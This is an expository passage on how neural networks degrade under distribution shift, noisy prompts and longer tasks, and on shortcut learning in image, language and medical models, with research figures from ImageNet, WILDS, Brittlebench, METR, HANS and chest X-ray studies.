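When the photograph gradually changed size, ResNet-18 switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6 per cent of the time. That averages between four and five switches over 30 steps, though a person would see the same object throughout. Some of these switches may do little harm, because ImageNet includes many similar breeds of dog, and a switch between two terriers counts the same as one between a terrier and an unrelated object. But each change in size was tiny, and none was chosen to fool the network.

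Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, had already been broken by other researchers with better attacks. It still made the network's answers switch 41 per cent less often on a smaller version of ImageNet-P. Training against changes chosen by an attacker can therefore help with ordinary changes even if it fails to stop attacks.

### New photographs of the same things

In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested a much milder and less artificial change than corrupting images. They built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks trained on the original training photographs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the old one. The new photographs showed the same 1,000 classes and had no added noise, but small differences in how people had selected them were enough to cause the drop.

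WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, collects changes that arise in real applications. One task is to identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in places where none of the training pictures were taken. Another is to classify land use in satellite images taken years after the training images. A third is to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

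Standard theory gives little guidance on how much accuracy to expect under unfamiliar conditions. It guarantees only that accuracy on the old and new data will differ by at most some measure of the distance between the two sets of data. If that distance is large, almost any result is consistent with the guarantee.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a far more regular pattern. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. They first stretched both scales with the function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which gives a gain from 98 to 99 per cent more weight than one from 50 to 51. With *A* for ordinary accuracy and *A*′ for accuracy under shift, the line is

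Φ⁻¹(*A*′) = *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(*A*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the shift but not on the model. For 219 models and the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in the stretched accuracy scores. It accounted for 98.4 per cent on the satellite images.

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift, but not off it. A model with higher ordinary accuracy therefore also did better under shift, though it still scored lower there than under ordinary conditions.

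On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, some methods that are not neural networks fell on the same line as deep networks. They included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training images, and random forests, which combine many simple decision trees. Waltz had expected systems that settle on the nearest match to cope with new cases. In this test they coped about as well as their ordinary accuracy predicted. All of these methods learn from examples, however, so the result does not compare learned systems with hand-coded ones.

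The line also doesn't show that the loss is gradual. The rebuilt test set is a single change, with no weaker or stronger versions, so it gives only two points on each model's curve. Those points could fit either a steady decline or a sudden drop.

### Broader training data

Effective robustness is how far a model's shifted accuracy is above the line. If a model has ordinary accuracy *A* and shifted accuracy *A*′, and the line predicts a shifted accuracy of *β*(*A*), then its effective robustness is *A*′ − *β*(*A*). Without this subtraction, any improvement in ordinary accuracy would look like an improvement in coping with change.

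The best-known gain of this kind came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. It scored 76.2 per cent on the original ImageNet test, the same as ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. On the rebuilt test, CLIP scored 70.1 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 64.3 per cent. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 25.2 per cent.

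When OpenAI's researchers then trained CLIP's final classifying step on ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine points, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Later experiments traced most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training images, not to its use of language. This makes the result harder to interpret as graceful degradation. CLIP's 400 million training images came from the internet and included a great many sketches, so sketches were probably not a new kind of image for CLIP, as they were for ResNet-101. Broad training data may help mainly by reducing the number of conditions that are new to the model.

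Miller and colleagues found that the effect of earlier forms of broad training varied by dataset. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the other models on the wildlife photographs, but the same line on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images.

### Where the line breaks

Among models trained only on the wildlife photographs, the line accounted for just 54 per cent of the variation. It also failed for some artificial corruptions, including simple random noise on CIFAR-10.

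The tumour task was the most worrying exception. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals scored between about 50 and 95 per cent on tissue from the new one. The task is to say whether a sample contains a tumour, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Miller and colleagues attributed the shift between hospitals largely to differences in how they stain and photograph tissue. Accuracy still varied widely after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered images reduced this variation considerably but did not remove it.

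A hospital choosing between two of these models could not tell the good one from the useless one by testing them on the original data. Engineers had the same problem with damage, because networks that behaved identically when intact differed in how well they tolerated faults. Finding out which cues the failing models relied on requires different experiments.

### Typos and quotation marks

Many current AI systems are language models, which meet a different kind of everyday noise in the form of spelling mistakes, stray punctuation and odd phrasing. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured its effect by altering the questions in existing tests without changing the correct answers. They sorted the alterations into four groups:

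- word-level changes, such as typos, split or merged words and extra spaces;
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question;
- augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
- paraphrases written by another language model.

Human experts and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and judged that 99.8 per cent kept all the crucial information. The table gives the average loss, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice tests.

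| Loss in *Brittlebench* | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

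Each figure is the loss from the most harmful alteration in its group, so the average loss from typos and similar noise would be smaller. Padding did the most damage to the two smallest models and had little effect on the commercial models. Word-level changes hurt every model, large or small, by a similar amount.

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many automated tests do to save computation, and they describe its results as a lower bound on its performance. More reasoning might reduce its losses, but perhaps not by much. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its overall accuracy rose, but its average loss from three of the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the newest commercial models in the study, and there are no comparable figures for GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 models.

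To see how accuracy declined, the researchers increased the number of alterations in each question for two of the larger open models. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated, which is graceful degradation in the original sense. Extra spaces and blank lines made little difference, however many were added. A few quotation marks had little effect, but more of them caused sharper drops. The same system can therefore decline smoothly under one kind of noise and abruptly under another that looks even more trivial to a person.

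Combining alterations did more damage. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in turn to the Qwen model with 8 billion weights, accuracy on one test fell by as much as 45 points. Applying the same two in the opposite order could have quite different effects.

### Why random noise does not always cancel

Random errors cancel in a unit that averages 10,000 cues, so it is puzzling that a few random typos should matter to a language model. One reason is that a typo can destroy a needed word. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) identify another in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*.

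Noise that averages zero in a unit's input can still shift its average output. Many modern networks use units that output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is 0 for a clean input, the output is also 0. If noise then moves the sum to +1 or −1 with equal probability, the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. If a later unit averages 1,000 outputs like this one, their independent fluctuations will mostly cancel, but the shift of 0.5 will remain.

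Zhou and colleagues call this shift perturbation-induced bias. For a component *M* of a network, an input *x* and a random change δ, the bias is the component's average output with the change minus its output without it, or E[*M*(*x* + δ)] − *M*(*x*). Their formula for how far noise can move an output adds the largest such bias to a term for random fluctuation, so the bias would remain even if the fluctuation were reduced to zero.

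The researchers proposed estimating the bias and subtracting it, which does not require retraining the whole model. If the noise shifts the outputs for two opposite answers in the same direction, moving the threshold between them can restore the right answers. No single correction will work if the noise shifts the two outputs towards each other. The researchers also found that noise improved performance on some tasks.

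The study tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using typos, invisible characters and format changes as noise. It deliberately kept only tasks in which noise lowered accuracy by more than 1 per cent, so it offers an explanation for such losses but does not estimate how common they are.

### Longer tasks

A difficult task is not the same as a noisy one, but advanced models now work on long assignments, and how their success declines with length is among the best-measured curves in the field. The research organisation METR times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it fits a curve to each model's results. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve is

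log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *α* reflects the model's ability and *β* determines how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. A model's time horizon is the length at which *p* is 50 per cent.

According to METR figures quoted in a 2025 forum post by tdo, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, and an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take 25 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points predicts success on about 36 per cent of tasks that take four and a half hours and 24 per cent of those that take nine. The predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no length at which the model suddenly stops working.

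The smoothness comes partly from the formula, which cannot represent a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily again. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

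Horizons have since become much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The upper end of the curve is less certain than the middle, because METR's earlier set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

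METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons that other analysts had projected onto METR's scale. At 80 per cent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the comparison mixes different tasks and different ways of judging success, and because it tests projections instead of METR's own measurements. Still, a large drop in performance between tidy tasks and messy ones would fit the results for image classifiers.

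### The same model in two setups

A language model acts through a harness, a program that passes it information, carries out the actions it chooses and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, shows unusually clearly how much the harness matters.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. The standard harness allows some memory by letting a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the standard run used the maximum reasoning effort, so too little reasoning is also unlikely to explain the lower score.

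The gap remained in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which by November had reached 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter. Faisal (2026) wrote in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100 per cent score came "only with a special test setup".

OpenAI had already investigated the problem in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed old material to make room for new. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first.

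It is debatable whether this is brittleness. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly, so OpenAI can fairly regard the standard harness as a handicap. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep it, since a common setup lets people compare models from different companies. The games were the same in both cases, but in one of them a change to the program around the model turned near failure into complete success. Anyone who builds a product around such a model has to write that program, and a score obtained with another harness may be a poor guide to how well theirs will work.

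In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, praised the model's ability to build symbolic descriptions of new games, but said the key unknown was how robust that ability is. The gap between harnesses shows how the model responds to a loss of memory. It doesn't answer Marcus's question, which was how the model would do on open-ended tasks outside the games.

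### Smooth averages and abrupt failures

Most of these curves show averages over many cases. An average can decline smoothly even if every case fails abruptly, as with the signs of the four-input associator's outputs. Suppose a classifier labels each photograph correctly until the fog reaches a critical density, and wrongly beyond it. If that density varies widely between photographs, accuracy falls gradually as the fog thickens.

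METR's data contain evidence of this pattern. The models attempted most tasks several times, and Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. The figure should have been about 60 per cent if each attempt were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. When a model has a 50 per cent success rate at some length, it is therefore largely because it reliably succeeds at some tasks of that length and reliably fails at others.

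Retrying helps more when failures are random than when the model always fails the same tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. If the model always solved the same half of the tasks, three attempts would still solve only 50 per cent of them. The real success rate over three attempts lies somewhere between these two figures.

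Rewording a question can change the result when repeating it would not. Romanou and colleagues divided the variation in a model's answers into two parts. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | question]) + E[Var(*Y* | question)].

The first part arises because some questions are harder than others, and the second because the model answers the same question correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of all the altered questions correctly. The second part is zero if it gets the same 80 per cent of questions right in every wording, and the first part is zero if it gets each question right in 80 per cent of its wordings. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second case a user cannot rely on any particular answer.

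Wording accounted for about half of the variation in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter of a smaller total in the commercial models. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each question only once per wording and some answers may have changed by chance. Even so, many individual answers can change when average accuracy falls by only a few points, since some go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong.

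A smooth decline in average performance is also weak evidence that neural networks differ from hand-coded programs. An exact-match index fails whenever a single detail in a query is wrong, but its average success rate can still appear to degrade gracefully as errors become more common. If each query has ten details, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, 90 per cent of queries succeed when that chance is 1 per cent, 82 per cent at 2 per cent, 60 per cent at 5 per cent and 35 per cent at 10 per cent.

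## Experiments that reveal shortcuts

Tests under unfamiliar conditions measure how much accuracy a model loses, but they seldom show why. One common cause is a shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass around them. To find a shortcut, researchers usually guess which cue a model relies on and then build test cases in which that cue points to the wrong answer.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

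A network could label the training pictures correctly by at least three rules. It could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller than the stars. Training rewards the network only for matching the labels, and all three rules match them. The rules would also score the same on a test set taken at random from the same collection, and a larger test set would only measure that score more precisely.

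### A cue that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose a model must choose between two equally common labels, and some cue agrees with the correct label in 95 per cent of training cases but only 50 per cent of the cases the model later meets in use. A model that uses only this cue scores 95 per cent in training and on any test from the same source, then 50 per cent in use, which is no better than guessing. It does the same calculation on every input and gives no error message. If it attached 95 per cent confidence to its answers before, it still does when half of them are wrong.

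Training for average accuracy would favour this cue even if the model had a more dependable one. Suppose the model can also classify objects by shape with 90 per cent accuracy, both in training and in use. Relying on shape alone would lower training accuracy by five points. Combining the two cues would not help, because when they disagree the best policy is to follow the shortcut, which has been right more often.

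If a second dependable cue is added, and the two are independent and each right 90 per cent of the time, the best policy in training becomes to follow the shortcut unless both cues contradict it. A model that does this scores about 98 per cent in training and 90 per cent in use. The harm from a shortcut therefore depends on how much other evidence the model weighs against it. As Geirhos and colleagues note, the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works, which leaves it with less of that evidence.

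### Judging a sentence by its words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That rule gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the first is changed to "The judge paid the actor".

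Training on MNLI, a standard set of 392,702 examples, favoured the rule. In the cases where it applied, 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89 per cent of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contained a negation such as "not". A model could handle those with a second crude rule and keep the original one.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. In each of its 30,000 sentence pairs, every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The correct answer is yes for half of them, so a model that answers yes whenever the words overlap scores 50 per cent. They tested four models, including BERT, which was one of the best language models of the time and scored 84 per cent on ordinary MNLI questions. All four were nearly always right when the answer was yes, but in most cases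 they were right less than 10 per cent of the time when it was no. BERT scored zero on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the answer was yes or no, so they were probably not using the same rule as the models.

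The researchers then added 30,000 new examples like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8 per cent. BERT and two of the other models did very well on HANS after this, while the fourth, which ignores word order, still failed where order mattered. BERT lost no accuracy on MNLI. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the additions, the results were mixed. In one case, the additions included passive sentences only where the answer was no. BERT then scored zero on passive sentences where the answer was yes, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut.

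### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

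A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The hospital was an easy cue, because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify whether an X-ray came from NIH or Mount Sinai more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Many of these differences would be hard for a person to see, like the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

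Within each hospital, the jointly trained network was little or no better than a network trained there alone. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai, compared with 0.802 for the separate network, and 0.733 at NIH, compared with 0.750. Its high score on the combined data must have come largely from telling the hospitals apart.

To test this directly, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

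| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had learned from. As the rates moved apart, it scored higher at those hospitals and lower in Indiana. Anyone choosing a model by its score at the original hospitals would therefore have picked the worst one for Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain without the shortcut.

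### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so a network could use any difference between the collections as a cue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH.

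The network's AUC was 0.992 on new X-rays from the same collections but 0.76 on X-rays from Valencia, Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a network on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images all came from one region. This network's AUC was 0.995 on images from the same source but 0.70 on the first set.

Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network's answers sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative collections. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent for the negative X-ray. It fell only from over 99.9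 to about 99 per cent for the positive one, so other features of the image also supported that answer. Both changes were larger than those from nearly all of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size.

Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network can often tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. If COVID-19 is more common among male patients than female patients at both hospitals, sex will help the network at both. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to look for the tube. It might do well on X-rays from any hospital but miss new patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis and don't have a tube yet.

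### Equal scores, different models

Networks trained on the same data can differ widely in how much they rely on a shortcut, even one that improves the training score. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary questions, but their scores on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

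According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the versions differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the random order of the training examples. Some used grammar, while others treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words.

A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut raises the ordinary score. For example, surgeons often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous. A network trained on pictures of these lesions will be more accurate if it uses the ink, so every copy should learn to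 use it. In an underspecified problem, different rules score about equally well, so which one a network learns can depend on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The copies' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On severely pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

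However, chance explains only a small part of the total loss. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, far more than the difference between lucky and unlucky copies. On very bright photographs the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so all the copies failed to about the same extent.

The same study found similar differences in medical models. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them were calibrated almost identically for the four familiar camera types but clearly differently for the new one. Ten copies of a network for identifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall.

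### New numbers in old problems

Language models may also use shortcuts in mathematics, for instance by recalling the answer to a published problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them. Most models scored lower than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, the drop was negligible.

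The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. For example, a problem about counting fruit might mention that some of the fruit is small. These remarks lowered performance by up to 65 per cent. The researchers hypothesised that language models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

The variation between versions was weaker evidence of fragility than Mirzadeh and colleagues took it to be. The best and worst of one model's 50 scores were more than 12 points apart, but each score came from only 100 problems. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of solving each problem, the best and worst of 50 scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The drop in scores from the original problems is better evidence, although some models may have done better on those problems because they had seen them in training.

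Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with newer models that anyone can download in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. They started from problems that GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, had answered correctly, changed the numbers, and kept 732 altered versions that passed their checks. In one original problem, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. In the altered version, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May.

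| Model | Correct on 2,000 original GSM8K problems | Correct on 732 altered problems | Reported drop, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion weights | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion weights | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 |

The reported drops are too large for two of the models. Barker and colleagues measured every drop from 100 per cent, but only GPT-OSS had solved all the original versions. DeepSeek-R1 could have solved at most 88 per cent of the problems that GPT-OSS solved, and Gemma 4 at most 86 per cent. If the 732 problems are typical of all those GPT-OSS solved, the real drops for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 were at most about 7 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

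Even the figure for GPT-OSS is probably partly due to chance. If the model had been given the unchanged problems again, it would have missed a few that it had solved the first time, perhaps as many as 6 per cent if its errors were completely random. According to the study, some apparent failures may also be answers that were cut off or unreadable. On two sets of shorter, simpler problems, all three models solved between 96 and 100 per cent of the altered versions.

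The leading commercial models are much stronger than these three. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof-checking programs have confirmed some of the proofs step by step. A shortcut that only predicts answers cannot produce a proof that passes this check, so the 2024 hypothesis is wrong as a general claim about language models. However, changing the numbers still seems to lower the scores of some open reasoning models by a few points on longer problems, and in the *Brittlebench* tests harmless changes in wording lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

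### Later tests of medical models

Most medical benchmarks check only the final answer, so they leave more room for shortcuts than a formal proof does. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks. The models often still answered questions about an image correctly when the researchers removed the image. Trivial changes to a question could also change a model's answer.

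A model that answers correctly without the image is not necessarily faulty, because the patient's age and symptoms may make one diagnosis much more likely than the others. A good doctor would use that information too. But when models can answer a benchmark's questions without the images, a high score is poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

Researchers have begun to check X-ray datasets for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each classify X-rays as positive or negative using a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If a network succeeds, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

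One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images for the Spanish data in which DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts. They had paired these with negative images from another collection, so even carefully curated images can become misleading when combined with others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that additional data does not necessarily help, but more accurately labelled and less biased data can.

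### Data, networks and hand-written rules

One reply to these experiments is that they expose faults in the data and the tests, and that any other learner would have made the same mistakes. There is good evidence for this. When DeGrave and colleagues replaced their network with simpler models, including one that fitted only a weighted sum of ready-made image features, performance dropped at least as much at new hospitals. Equalising pneumonia rates removed most of the performance gap between hospitals, and training on extra examples fixed most failures on HANS. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint.

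People who write rules by hand also choose convenient proxies. Zech and colleagues needed to know which Mount Sinai X-rays showed a hernia, but had too few cases to train a model to read the radiologists' reports. Instead, they used a rule that counted an X-ray as positive if its report contained the word "hernia". The rule would also have counted an X-ray whose report said "no hernia".

But the training data only partly determine what a network learns. The 100 versions of BERT learned different rules from identical examples. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons. On HANS, a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure did better on some types of question than two others trained on the same examples. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust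 Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a training method that stops a network from using the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The method improved results at outside hospitals without new data.

As defenders of networks argue, no method can learn a distinction from data alone if the data do not contain it. But critics are also right that when several rules fit the data, the network's design, training method and even random seed affect which one it learns. A person sorting stars from moons would choose shape because of knowledge from outside the training pictures. A programmer can write that knowledge into a rule, though programmers do not always do so, as the hernia example shows.

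The two kinds of proxy also differ in how easily people can find them. Anyone who reads the hernia rule can predict when it will fail. The pneumonia network had almost 7 million weights, and nobody could read its rule from them. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, and Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell X-rays from the two places apart without error in 6,254 test images. They discovered an obvious reason only when they looked through the images by hand. The emergency department's machines came from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored their images with black and white reversed.

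## Tests of whether a system signals its own failure

Zech and colleagues found the reversed images because they suspected a shortcut and looked for it. Few users of a finished system will do this, so most depend on the system for some sign that it has failed.

### Programs that stop

Programmers build signals of failure into hand-coded software. A type check rejects an operation on the wrong kind of data, such as subtracting a name from a date, often before the program runs. An assertion states a condition that the programmer expects to hold at a certain point, such as a drug dose being greater than zero, and stops the program if the condition is false. An exception interrupts a program that cannot complete an operation, such as opening a file that does not exist. If the programmer has not written code to handle the problem, the program ends with an error message.

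*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) argues that a software module should be fail-fast, meaning that it should either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". Gray worked at Tandem, a company that built fault-tolerant computers.

Stopping helps because something else can then take over. Gray's failure statistics showed that software and administration were major causes of failure, and that faults in finished software were often transient, so retrying an operation might well succeed. Gray therefore recommended running processes in pairs. When one stops, its partner continues the work, and a transaction mechanism cancels any half-finished changes so that the partner starts from consistent data. A process that kept running after a fault could fill the database with errors. A database engineer interviewed in ACM Queue compared the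 principle to the medical rule of doing no harm, and said it works because engineers have kept enough redundancy to recover.

A crash is therefore partly a safety feature, because it protects reliability, but it reduces availability. Gray defined reliability as not doing the wrong thing and availability as doing the right thing on time. A payroll program can stop until morning, but the software that keeps an aircraft level has to keep running.

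These checks also catch only errors that a programmer thought to test for. MYCIN's cholera advice would have passed any type check, since tetracycline is a real drug and two weeks is a valid duration. Programmers can also write code that catches an exception and ignores it, and some deployed hand-coded programs have failed silently for years.

### A label for every input

An ordinary image classifier has no equivalent of an exception. Its last layer computes a score *z_i* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

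*p_i* = e^(*z_i*) / Σ e^(*z_j*), summed over all the classes.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a network trained only on cats and dogs will divide all of its probability between "cat" and "dog" even when given a photograph of a teapot. The best a user can hope for is a roughly even split.

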